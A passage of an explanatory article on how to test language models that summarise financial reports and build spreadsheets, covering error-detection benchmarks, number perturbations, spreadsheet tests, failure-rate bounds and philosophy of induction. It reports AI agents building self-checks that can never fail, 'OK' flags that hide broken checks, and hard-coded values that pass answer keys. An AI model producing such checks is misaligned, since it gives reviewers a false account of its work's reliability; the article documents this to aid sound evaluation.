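The reports are public, so a model could also detect an altered figure because it has memorised the original. Panda accepts that he can't rule this out, but argues that memorisation would also cause false alarms on the unaltered accounts. Memorisation seems unlikely to do this, since those accounts should match the memorised figures. Testing with invented companies, or with reports published after the model's knowledge cutoff, would settle the question.

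### Finding an error and saying where it is

*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than whether models could detect that an error existed. The researchers collected 371 statements from large companies. Because companies keep their real records private, the researchers used GPT-4 to invent transactions that added up to the figures in each statement. They also used it to plant four kinds of error in the statements: a missing row, a wrong number, an extra row, and a row in the wrong category. The models received each statement with its transactions, so they could compare the two instead of relying only on the accounting identities.

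The next table shows the results for 150 statements with one error and 150 with several.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, one error | GPT-4, one error | GPT-4, several errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the statement is incorrect | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name the type of error | 76.4% | 89.9% | 75.2% |
| Identify the row | 41.8% | 73.7% | 58.7% |
| Cite the right accounting standard first | 13.7% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
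| Complete every stage, including a corrected statement | 2.5% | 4.1% | 3.0% |

The perfect scores in the top row should be treated with caution because the published prompt described the input as "an incorrect financial statement". A model could have scored 100% without reading the statement. But Wang and colleagues also report that both models correctly accepted every unaltered statement, and a model relying on the prompt's description would have rejected them. Either the models ignored that description, or the researchers worded it differently for the unaltered statements.

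Wang and colleagues conclude that the models struggled to explain the errors. The scores for locating errors and citing standards support this, but the score for explanations does not. That score measures how close an explanation is in meaning to a reference answer, and GPT-4 averaged 0.88 for single errors, above the 0.85 the researchers required for success. The test in the bottom row is also very strict, because the corrected statement had to match the reference almost word for word. Both models are now several generations old.

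A later test, *FinRule-Bench* (Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap between detecting errors and identifying them. The researchers wrote 16 accounting rules and a program to check each one. They used 1,117 unaltered statements as controls and planted errors by changing only the numbers, not the formatting. When a statement could break several rules at once, GPT-4o, the best of the four models tested, correctly judged whether the statement broke any in up to 80% of cases, but listed exactly the right rules in only 34%.

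Human reviewers and models make different mistakes. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses 973 financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. The documents are mostly in Chinese, and all were published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Of the errors that required reasoning to detect, such as growth given as 10.9% in the text but 5.7% in a table, GPT-4o found 57% and human reviewers found 44%. But only 28% of GPT-4o's reports of such errors were correct, compared with 85% of the reviewers'. In one false alarm, GPT-4o reported "2025" as an impossible date.

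The comparison is not entirely fair. GPT-4o planted the errors itself, which may have made them easier for it to find. But a reported error counted as correct only if its type was also right, so some of GPT-4o's apparent false alarms were real errors with the wrong label. The documents did not include balance sheets or income statements.

### Altered numbers in claims

*NumPert*, the November 2025 study mentioned earlier, used 260 true and 604 false claims from fact-checking sources, each with a document as evidence. The researchers asked models whether each claim was true. They then changed numbers in the true claims, but not in the evidence, so that the right verdict became "false".

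| Model | Original true claims accepted | Random new number rejected | Number raised by 10% and written in words, rejected | Minus sign added, rejected | Number hidden, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 89.2% | 86.4% | 33.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7% | 96.7% | 83.6% | 54.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 90.6% | 73.2% | 47.1% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3% | 91.1% | 68.5% | 62.7% | 10.8% |

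The models usually changed their verdict when a random number replaced the real one. GPT-5 accepted 76% of the original claims, which serve as controls, but only about 11% of the altered ones, so its verdicts depended on the numbers.

Models did much worse with minus signs, often treating "-4%" as a typing error for "4%". Only 51 claims had this alteration, and a human reader might sometimes make the same assumption. The assumption would be dangerous in accounts, where a minus sign can turn a profit into a loss.

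The low scores for hidden numbers are harder to interpret. The researchers replaced digits with "#" symbols and expected the verdict "false", but a claim with a missing number is unverified rather than false, so Panda's label of "not enough information" would fit better. Accepting such a claim is still a mistake, which the models often made by filling in the number from the evidence.

For some models, the researchers added examples of altered claims to the prompt as a warning. With this warning, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 88% of the claims with minus signs, up from 59%, but accepted only 63% of the original true claims, down from 72%. Qwen3-32B also became stricter in its reasoning. When a claim gave $330,000 and the evidence gave $300,000, it had called the difference a minor discrepancy, but after the warning it used the difference as a reason to reject the claim.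 This may be an improvement for accounts, where a 10% difference matters, but a warning can also increase false alarms.

### Checking accounts and summarising them

A summary is accurate if it matches the document. A document is consistent if its own figures match one another. A model can therefore summarise accurately without checking consistency, and the two tasks can call for opposite responses to the same alteration:

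| Alteration | Right answer from a consistency check | Right change in a summary of revenue, profit and total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue raised from 480 to 500, with costs and all related figures adjusted to match | No error | Revenue becomes 500 and growth 25% |
| Receivables raised from 70 to 74, with total assets left at 330 | Error | None |

A model could pass every test of tracking by copying the relevant lines and calculating growth, without ever adding up the assets. It would then accurately summarise accounts that contain an obvious error. A program that checks accounting identities can find an error in total assets without being able to tell which figures a reader needs. It would also miss a revenue figure adjusted so that the accounts still add up.

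Real misstatements can resemble that adjusted figure more than a single wrong line, because people who falsify accounts try to keep them consistent. Success at finding planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a model can find fraud. For this reason, *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses real filings, the companies' later corrections and SEC enforcement cases instead of planted errors.

Results for the same models on different tests also suggest that the abilities are separate. GPT-4.1 was only a few points less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 at restoring hidden figures in FAITH, but in Panda's test it flagged nearly all the unaltered accounts, while Claude flagged none. This evidence is only suggestive because the two tests used different prompts and documents. Panda also treats it as a hypothesis that the two abilities are independent, because he did not test both on the same accounts.

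Training provides more direct evidence. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to find errors in financial documents, its F1 score on that task rose from 43% to 54%, but its score for generating financial text barely changed, from 22.5 to 21.9. They also conclude that training on tasks such as summarisation does not improve error detection, but their evidence is mixed. Of two financial models they compared with the general model both were built on, one was better at finding errors (16% against 10%) and the other was worse (3%).

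A model may also leave out an error it could have found because nobody asked it to check. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) gave 15 models problems that contained a flawed assumption. The models rarely pointed out the flaw on their own, but when told to check for errors, several found most of the flaws, and GPT-4.1 found 73%. A summary that mentions no errors is therefore weak evidence that the accounts are consistent, even if the model is able to find errors. Users who want a check as well as a summary should ask for one, and the check is more useful if they have first tried the same request on accounts known to be correct.

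## Spreadsheets recalculated with new inputs

In the tests described so far, the model gives an answer, and a tester who changes the accounts has to ask it again. Models increasingly respond with a formula or short program instead, which a computer can apply to new figures without the model. The tester can then test a changed input very quickly, just by typing a different number into a cell.

Suppose the company with revenue of 480 earned 250 from products, 50 from licences and 180 from services. A model enters these figures in cells B1, B2 and B3 of a spreadsheet and puts the total in D1. The table shows three ways to fill D1 and what the cell displays as the inputs change.

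| Content of D1 | Original | Services raised to 200 | Products raised to 270 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| =B1+B2+180 | 480 | 480 | 500 |
| =SUM(B1:B3) | 480 | 500 | 500 |

All three look identical until an input changes. The first is a hard-coded value, a fixed number entered where a formula should be. The second is a formula that contains a hard-coded value. A tester who changed only the product revenue would see the correct 500 and might wrongly conclude that the formula works.

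FM Magazine's *Financial modelling with AI* asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for results under three levels of indirect costs and three tax rates. Both gave all nine results correctly, but hard-coded them as plain numbers without formulas. To try a fourth tax rate, a user would have had to ask again or build the calculation themselves.

### One solution, several files

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the *SpreadsheetBench* test from 912 questions on online Excel forums, where people had posted a spreadsheet and asked for help. Some of the forum solutions seemed to work only for the posted example, so the researchers had Excel specialists change the data in each file twice and work out the right answer for each version. This produced 2,729 test files, about three per question. The specialists concentrated on awkward cases that occur in practice, such as an empty cell that should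 contain a zero.

The model is given the question and the first few rows of a file, then writes one program. The tester runs that program on every version of the file and compares the output cells with the right answers. Ma and colleagues also moved the tables to different positions, so that a model that had memorised a solution from a forum could not just repeat it.

They used two scoring rules. If there are N questions, and the program for question i passes kᵢ of its nᵢ versions, then

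partial credit = (1/N) Σ kᵢ/nᵢ,

strict score = (1/N) Σ 1[kᵢ = nᵢ].

Under the strict rule, an answer gets credit only if it passes every version. If the three columns of the table above were three versions of one file, the typed 480 would pass one version, the formula containing 180 would pass two, and the SUM formula would pass all three. The three answers would average 67% with partial credit and 33% under the strict rule.

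| Who wrote the solutions | Partial credit | Strict | Share of partial credit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.34% | 1.64% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 18.35% | 15.02% | 18% |
| Excel experts, on 50 of the questions | 71.33% | 62.00% | 13% |

The partial-credit score is also the average result of testing each solution on one randomly chosen version of its file. The last column therefore shows the share of solutions passing such a test that would fail on another version of the same file. For GPT-4o, that share is nearly one in five.

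A program with a sensible general rule can still fail on an empty cell, so not all of those failures come from answers fitted to one file. This may also be why the human experts lost points.

Passing every version shows that the program works, but not that the finished spreadsheet contains formulas. Ma and colleagues compared only cell values, so a program that calculates each total correctly and then writes it into the file as a fixed number would get full marks. A user who received the file without the program would have totals that don't update when the inputs change.

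### Scores in 2026

Systems now score far higher on this test. Google reports that Gemini in Google Sheets scored 70.48% on the full set of questions, which it describes as close to human experts. That description fits the experts' partial-credit score of 71.33% better than their strict score of 62%. In June 2026, GMT8 Press' *WPS AI Excel Agent tops the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, surpassing Microsoft and OpenAI* reported 73.46% for WPS AI and described this as the first time that WPS had beaten the experts. The experts answered only 50 questions, so a two-point lead means little. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reports that GRID's spreadsheet system, running on Claude Sonnet, scored 91.25% on a checked subset of 400 questions. Google and GRID were both reporting on their own products, and scores on the subset are not comparable with scores on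 the full set.

The successor, *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), is much harder. It has 321 business tasks, such as completing a company valuation spread over many sheets. It compares each result with one reference workbook instead of several versions, so it does not directly test whether a solution works on new data.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models tested, completing 34.9% of the tasks. On the financial-model tasks, which required changes to an average of 1,165 cells, it got an average of 89.7% of the required cells right but completed only 34% of the tasks without error. If errors were independent, a 10% error rate would leave almost no task free of them, so the errors must be concentrated in some of the workbooks, as we would expect when one wrong cell feeds many others.

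Some tasks require models to repair planted errors, including numbers hard-coded into formulas. Claude restored an average of 39.5% of the cells affected by hard-coded numbers, the highest score of the eight. But the scoring compares computed values, so a hard-coded number that happened to equal the right input would count as correct even if the model left it there.

### Workbooks with the right numbers that still fail

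Two other tests from 2026 examine the formulas as well as the results. In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) had AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools, build complete financial workbooks. In one task, a version of Claude had to simulate more than 1,000 rows of trades, but it calculated the results elsewhere and pasted them in as fixed numbers. The numbers were correct, but they would not have updated if an assumption in the workbook changed. Yen and colleagues found that ChatGPT Pro and the Claude and ChatGPT add-ins for Excel also tended to hard-code values, usually correct ones.

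In another task, Claude had to add up a company's earnings over the last four quarters, but its formulas were off by one quarter. The result was still right because the quarterly figures were similar. Suppose a company earned 120 in each of the last five quarters. The latest four add up to 480, and so do the four ending one quarter earlier. If the latest quarter's earnings rise to 140, the right total becomes 500, but the misplaced formula still gives 480.

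A language model that Yen and colleagues used as a judge found both faults by reading the workbooks. Comparing the answers with a key would have missed them. Of its 408 verdicts, 92% matched those of human experts. When the researchers planted faults in correct workbooks, the judge found all five cases of hard-coded values and all six of faulty ranges, but neither of the two formulas that would go wrong when copied to other cells.

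The follow-up, *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), is stricter. A hard-coded number fails even if it is right, because a reviewer can't tell whether the workbook calculated it. The researchers asked more than 20 agents to build 101 workbooks from scratch and graded them on 129 criteria. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex software, passed only 16%.

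Many of the criteria cover layout and documentation, so 16% is not the share of workbooks that calculate correctly. On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, the most accurate agent answered every question correctly in 59% of cases. The same model usually got similar numbers in different commercial products, but its pass rate varied widely. The software around a model therefore seems to affect the workbook's quality more than the accuracy of its results.

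In one task, agents had to forecast a company's three financial statements for every day of a ten-year period and answer 130 questions. Only Claude Fable 5.1, working in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, got all 130 right. Its workbook still failed because its dates and ten-year period were fixed, and it broke when key inputs changed substantially. Eleven of the 14 agents that used commercial or standard coding software built similarly rigid timelines.

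Poeltl and colleagues based this on a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the formulas and inferred what would happen if the inputs changed. They did not change the inputs and recalculate. When the judge was checked against human experts on 12 workbooks, across all kinds of criteria, it missed 11% of the faults and reported a fault in 2% of the cases where there was none. Recalculating the workbook would give more direct evidence, at least for the inputs the tester changes.

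### What a visible rule adds

A spreadsheet formula shows how a result is calculated, whereas a tester has to infer the procedure when a chatbot gives only a number. Anyone who reads =SUM(B1:B3) can see that it adds the three cells correctly for any numbers, including those nobody has tested.

Reading a formula can also reveal errors that changing an input misses. Suppose a model calculates revenue growth as =D1/400−1. This gives 20% when revenue is 480 and 25% when it is 500, so it passes a test that changes only this year's revenue. But the 400 is hard-coded, so the formula will be wrong when someone enters the next pair of years. The model may also have taken the 400 from its training data instead of the accounts. The formula can't confirm this, but it shows which number to check against the accounts.

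A saved formula gives the same result every time for the same inputs, whereas a model's results can vary between runs. The spreadsheet also does the arithmetic, and would have calculated the hundredth powers in Hurst's experiment correctly.

These benefits depend on someone being able to follow the formulas. In one of the hardest tasks set by Poeltl and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 gave correct answers using deeply nested formulas across about 150,000 cells. A reviewer could in principle inspect every cell, but in practice would have to rely on samples and recalculation.

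### Errors that survive recalculation

A formula's output can change whenever its inputs do and still be wrong. The table lists four faults of this kind, each with an input change that would expose it.

| Fault | Example | Change that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong column | The total for this year adds last year's figures | Change only this year's figures |
| Range too short | The total covers B1 to B3, but a new business appears in B4 | Add a row |
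| Wrong definition | Gross profit includes other operating income when it should not | Change other operating income, which should have no effect |
| Outdated text | A typed sentence gives growth of 20%, but the growth cell now shows 25% | Change revenue and reread the text |

*SpreadsheetBench 2* includes an example similar to the first fault. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a bank's financial model and used textbook formulas, such as equity divided by the number of shares. But the formulas referred to the wrong cells because Claude had not followed the workbook's layout, and only 4.1% of the required cells were right.

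Yen and colleagues illustrate the second fault with a total that covers three salespeople. When a fourth, Diana, joins the list, the total leaves out her sales of $6,700. Changing the other three people's sales would not reveal the omission, because the total responds correctly to all of them. Excel's table feature avoids the problem by extending the range automatically. Adding up the entire column would also include Diana's sales, but the total would then have to go in another column, and large workbooks could slow down.

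A wrong definition is harder to find because the tester needs to know the right one. In the ten-year forecasting task, seven agents reported the balance of the money shareholders had paid in (933.6 million) instead of the cash flow from it (26.4 million), which the question asked for. In a different task, another agent calculated pay as if staff received a full monthly salary twice a month. A formula with that mistake would respond to any change in salary but always give double the right amount.

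The best systems now fail mainly because they misread instructions or show poor professional judgement. Poeltl and colleagues attribute 44% of wrong attempts to misread instructions, 28% to poor judgement and 11% to errors in building the spreadsheet model. Misreading and poor judgement together account for 85% of wrong attempts by the Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52% for the weaker agents. Better agents have mostly stopped making the errors that a spreadsheet specialist would notice from the formulas alone, so a reviewer increasingly has to compare the workbook with the instructions and the accounts.

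The newsletter AI in Finance Meetup gives similar advice based on another test, Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark*. It recommends that reviewers spend their time on the assumptions and the origin of each number, because AI already gets the structure right. This advice is sensible for finding wrong answers, but a reviewer who ignored the structure would miss the rigid timelines that Poeltl and colleagues found.

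The checks that agents build into their own workbooks provide limited reassurance. GPT-6 Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always does, so the check could never fail. A workbook by Grok 4.6 showed an overall status of "OK" unless a check displayed "FAIL", so it would still show "OK" if a check broke and displayed an error code instead. Poeltl and colleagues found misleading "OK" flags in dozens of workbooks from several agents. A tester can look for this fault by breaking a figure and seeing whether the flag changes.

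The written summary needs a separate check because it may not be linked to the calculation. Poeltl and colleagues found that several weaker models often typed the workbook's summary page as fixed text, which stays the same when the results change. Recalculation can't update a summary in the chat window either, because it is outside the workbook. A spreadsheet can insert the current growth rate into a sentence, but the words around it may still be wrong. If revenue fell from 400 to 360, the sentence could read "Revenue rose by −10%".

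## How much a series of passed tests proves

Unlike a spreadsheet formula, a written summary contains no rule that a tester can inspect, so the tester has to try more documents and count the failures. Even with no failures, the number of passes limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

### The highest failure rate that fits the results

Let p be the chance that a model fails on a randomly chosen document. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which such a run would have a 5% chance:

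(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model passes all n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. At any higher rate, a run without failures would have less than a 5% chance. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n.

| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound | Shortcut, 3/n |
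|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The shortcut is useless for one test but accurate for larger numbers of tests. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to doctors for series of more than 30 patients, because surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has lost none of 60 patients could still have an underlying death rate of nearly 5%.

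The bound does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. It means that if the true rate were 4.9%, 60 tests would all pass only 5% of the time. Anyone who wants a probability for the rate itself has to say how likely each rate seemed before the tests. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, the chance that the next test passes is

∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿdp = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

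with both integrals running from 0 to 1. That is 67% after one pass, 92% after ten and 98.4% after 60.

Using an upper bound as an estimate can also mislead. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds in further calculations to be cautious may backfire, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. For example, if a system finds a table, reads it and then writes a sentence, and each step has passed 60 separate tests, combining the three bounds gives a failure rate of 14% for the whole system. If all failure rates are assumed equally likely for each step before testing, the 95% limit calculated for the three steps together is about 10%. Testing the whole system on 60 documents is simpler and, if it never fails, gives a 95% bound of 4.9%.

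### From single figures to whole summaries

A tester can measure the error rate per figure or per summary, and the two can be very different. If a summary contains 40 figures and each is independently right 99% of the time, the whole summary is right only 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰).

Errors often cluster, such as when a model misreads one table and gets every figure from it wrong. If 100 summaries contain 40 figures each, a 1% error rate means 40 wrong figures out of 4,000. That leaves 99 summaries fully correct if all the errors are in one summary, but only 60 if each is in a different one.

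A tester could show that at least 95% of summaries are wholly right by checking 59 summaries and finding no error. If the tester counted single figures instead, they would need to show an error rate below about 0.13% per figure, which takes 2,337 figures without an error. That is about the same amount of checking, since 59 summaries of 40 figures each contain 2,360 figures. But the calculation from single figures assumes that errors are independent, while the count of whole summaries works even if errors cluster.

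### What counts as a separate test

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* lists three conditions for the 3/n rule: each test must have two possible outcomes, the tests must be independent, and the probability of failure must stay constant. The first condition is easy to meet if the tester decides in advance how to score a hedged answer, but the other two are harder.

Suppose a model misreads one table layout, found in 10% of reports, and reads every other layout perfectly. Someone who makes 20 changes to a single random report has a 90% chance of seeing 20 passes, because all 20 results depend on that report's layout. Someone who makes one change to each of 20 random reports has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing 20 passes. The 20 changes to one report are good evidence about that report, but they count as roughly one test of reports in general. The upper bound on the failure rate, at 95% confidence,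 is therefore 95% rather than the 14% that 20 independent passes would give.

Using a second model as a check has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why two programs written by separate teams still tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, that suggests the input is hard and the other program is more likely to fail too. If two models fail independently on 10% of reports each, both fail on 1%. But if a fifth of reports are hard, and each model independently fails on half of those and none of the rest, both fail on 5%.

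The sample must also resemble the documents that people will use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs. If all 60 test reports came from large companies, but 30% of the reports in use come from small ones, the tests don't directly measure how the model performs on that 30%. If the model fails on every small-company report, the overall failure rate could be as high as 33% (0.7 × 4.9% + 30%).

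Finally, the result may no longer hold when someone changes the model, the prompt or the search system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the damage. The only way they see to regain full confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. Replacing a model is usually a much bigger change than a repair. Results for the old version are still some evidence about the new one, but Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, so nobody can say how many of the old passes should count.

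### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about systems whose failure could kill people. Rules for civil aircraft required fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They calculated what testing could show about such a system. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failure, and the observer had no earlier opinion about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

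t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so an even chance of a billion more hours without failure requires a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. For separate tests, if all failure rates are again assumed equally likely at the start, the chance of passing m more tests after passing n is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A model that has passed 60 tests therefore has only about an even chance (61/121) of passing another 60.

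Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving the rare ones. In one military control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

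A development method's past successes don't make up for the limits of testing a new product. If the method has produced five successful products out of five, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), with n = 5, gives the next one an 86% chance of success. Combining this record with test results justifies more confidence, but by one estimate not dramatically more.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at the paper, acknowledged that cheap computing had made far larger tests possible. It argued that the main source of doubt then becomes the testing equipment and the oracle, which judges whether outputs are right. The same applies to summaries. A program could check 30,000 altered reports, find no errors, and so support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But if it can't recognise a figure from the wrong quarter, no number of passes can show that this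 kind of error is rare.

They also objected to readers who attributed to them a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000, on the reliability anyone can establish. The limit depends on the system and the budget. Summaries of quarterly results rarely need to be as reliable as an aircraft, and passing tests on 300 reports is enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

### Why no number of passes amounts to proof

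All these calculations assume that the model will treat the next document as it treated the earlier ones. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher Hume asked what could justify such an assumption. Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume argued as follows:

1. Logic alone cannot guarantee it, because we can imagine without contradiction that nature changes its course.
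2. The justification must therefore come from experience, which shows that the future has resembled the past so far.
3. But using that experience to predict the future already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so the argument is circular.

Hume concluded that we expect the future to resemble the past out of habit, not because of an argument. The bound on the error rate makes the same assumption. It applies the evidence from 60 correct summaries to the 61st report by treating p, the chance of an error in (1 − p)ⁿ, as constant. The 60 passes cannot show that p will stay the same, and neither can the fact that it seemed the same for the 30th and 31st reports.

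Hume also wondered how a hundred cases could support a conclusion that one case does not, if the hundred are no different from the one. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, running one report a hundred times adds no evidence beyond the first run, but running a hundred different reports adds a great deal, because each could have exposed a fault that the others could not. Hume could still reply that applying those results to a new report assumes that new cases will resemble past ones.

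The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that even someone who accepts this assumption has to decide what will stay uniform. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first observed before some future date, and blue otherwise. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that emeralds first observed after that date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

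One procedure for calculating revenue growth always divides the increase by last year's revenue. Another does so until the end of 2026 and then divides by this year's revenue. If revenue rises from 400 to 480, both give 20% in December 2026, but the second gives 16.7% in January 2027. Every test a model passes in 2026 therefore supports both procedures.

It is hard to reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need to mention the date to define "green". Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in many more predictions. One rule of this kind is a practical worry for language models, because a model that relies on recall can succeed on reports published before its knowledge cutoff and fail on later ones.

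Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein raises a doubt about which rule someone was following. In his example, a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" the person had always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so the right answer is 5. Kripke observes, in a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that the person's past contains "only a finite number of examples" of the rule. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125 and asks what fact about the person made "plus" mean addition. The doubt is not about arithmetic or memory, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*.

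Suppose a tester has scored profit growth for 60 companies using (c − b)/b, where b is last year's profit and c is this year's, and all 60 made a profit in both years. The next company went from a loss of 10 to a profit of 20. The formula gives (20 + 10)/(−10) = −300%, although profit rose by 30. Dividing by the size of the loss gives +300%, and many analysts would give no percentage. All three rules give the same results for the 60 earlier companies, so those cases can't show which rule is right for this one.

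The tester can add a rule for losses, but Kripke's sceptic would then ask what determines the meaning of the words in that rule. In the solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, a community can say that someone means addition by "plus" if that person's answers agree with the community's in enough cases. A test relies in much the same way on agreement among accountants about how to report growth after a loss.

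### Beliefs that would change with the facts

An input-change test asks how the output would differ if the accounts were different. Philosophers have used a similar question to define knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged extract from a 1981 book, starts from the idea that a true belief can be a matter of luck. To count as knowledge, it must also meet two conditions, which together make it a belief that "tracks the truth":

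| Nozick's condition | Matching change to the accounts |
|---|---|
| If the fact were false, the person would not believe it | Raise revenue from 480 to 500, after which the summary should no longer give growth of 20% |
| If the fact were true, the person would believe it | Reorder the paragraphs, after which the summary should still give 20% |

The test is stricter than the first condition because only a growth rate of 25% passes it, while any rate other than 20% would meet the first condition. The test also doesn't assume that the model has beliefs, and it checks the summary against the document rather than the world. If a company falsifies its accounts, a model can track the document perfectly and still give the reader false information about the company.

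In an example Nozick takes from other philosophers, Henry sees a real barn in a region full of papier-mâché copies. He correctly believes it is a barn, but he would have believed the same of a copy, so he does not know that it is a barn. Accounts can also contain figures that are easy to confuse, such as Gap's adjusted and unadjusted margins. A model that takes the first margin it finds works well on a report with only one margin but is unreliable on a report with two.

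In the other example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would lie to her and she would still believe he was well, yet she seems to know that he is well when she sees him. Nozick's solution is to keep the method of forming the belief fixed, so all that matters is what she would conclude from seeing him if he were ill. A large change to the input can also switch a model's method. If revenue is changed from 480 to 4,800, the model might disregard the table and answer from recall, even though it had read the original table correctly. The failure would then show that a large change can make the model abandon the document, not that it had ignored the original. Changing 480 to 500 is less likely to cause the switch.

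### What makes one pass better evidence than another

Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction, including the prediction that an untested model will work. It therefore gives no reason to trust an untested model as much as a tested one, or to treat an easy test like a hard one. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, bases her account of evidence on the difference between easy and hard tests. In her account, a claim has passed a severe test if the test would very probably have exposed a problem had the claim been false.

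If the true failure rate is p or higher, the probability of at least one failure in n independent tests is at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Claim about the failure rate | After 10 passes | After 60 passes | After 300 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 65% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Below 5% | 40% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Below 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |

Sixty passes are therefore good evidence for a rate below 5% and poor evidence for one below 1%.

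The variety of the tests matters as well as their number. Correct summaries of sixty unaltered reports from before the knowledge cutoff can support the claim that the model has a low error rate on similar reports, but they cannot show whether the model reads the reports. A few well-chosen changes to the reports can rule out that the model is recalling, copying or giving a fixed answer, at least for those documents. Someone who wants to rely on the model for new reports needs both kinds of evidence.

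Severe testing does not solve the "grue" problem, because there will always be a rival hypothesis that no available test could rule out. For example, no test in December could have detected a procedure that changes in January, so the claim that the model will still work in January has not passed a severe test. Other evidence may support that claim, such as a developer's promise to keep the version fixed, and the tester can run new tests in January.

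### What a failure proves

One summary with the wrong revenue is enough to disprove the claim that a model always reports the revenue in the accounts. No finite number of passed tests can prove the claim, because the model could get the next report wrong.

This asymmetry is weaker in practice because some reported failures are errors in the test. The tester may have left the old figure in a chart or miscalculated the expected answer. When Cho and colleagues checked reported failures by hand, only around 60% were genuine. A tester should therefore check each failure before drawing a conclusion, and check a sample of passes just as carefully. Checking only the failures would remove false failures but leave false passes in the results.

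Most users only need a model to be right at least, say, 95% of the time, and one failure does not refute that. Even a model with a 1% failure rate has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 60 tests. One failure in 60 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 7.7%, from 4.9% with no failures.

### A test plan for quarterly reports

An investment firm might use a chatbot to summarise quarterly reports if fewer than 5% of the summaries had errors in the main figures. The plan below uses 60 reports.

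The firm first records the model version, prompt, file format and settings it is testing. It turns web search off, so the result applies only to use without search. It then lists the figures that every summary must contain, such as revenue, growth from a year earlier, operating margin and net profit, with rules for rounding and for companies that made a loss.

A quick trial before the full test can save money. DevelopSense's *Experience Report* (2025) recommends a "first-hurdle test", which starts with a question that the chatbot may well get wrong. In its example, ChatGPT was asked what number a diagram of a neural network was, answered 8 and invented an explanation. *Experience Report* argues that if a chatbot fails such a question, there is no reason to expect it to do better on harder ones. That goes too far, because an odd question about a diagram is weak evidence about reading accounts.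 One difficult quarterly report would be a better hurdle. If the chatbot fails, the firm might not need to run the full test. A pass should not count towards the 60, because the firm chose the report for its difficulty and not at random.

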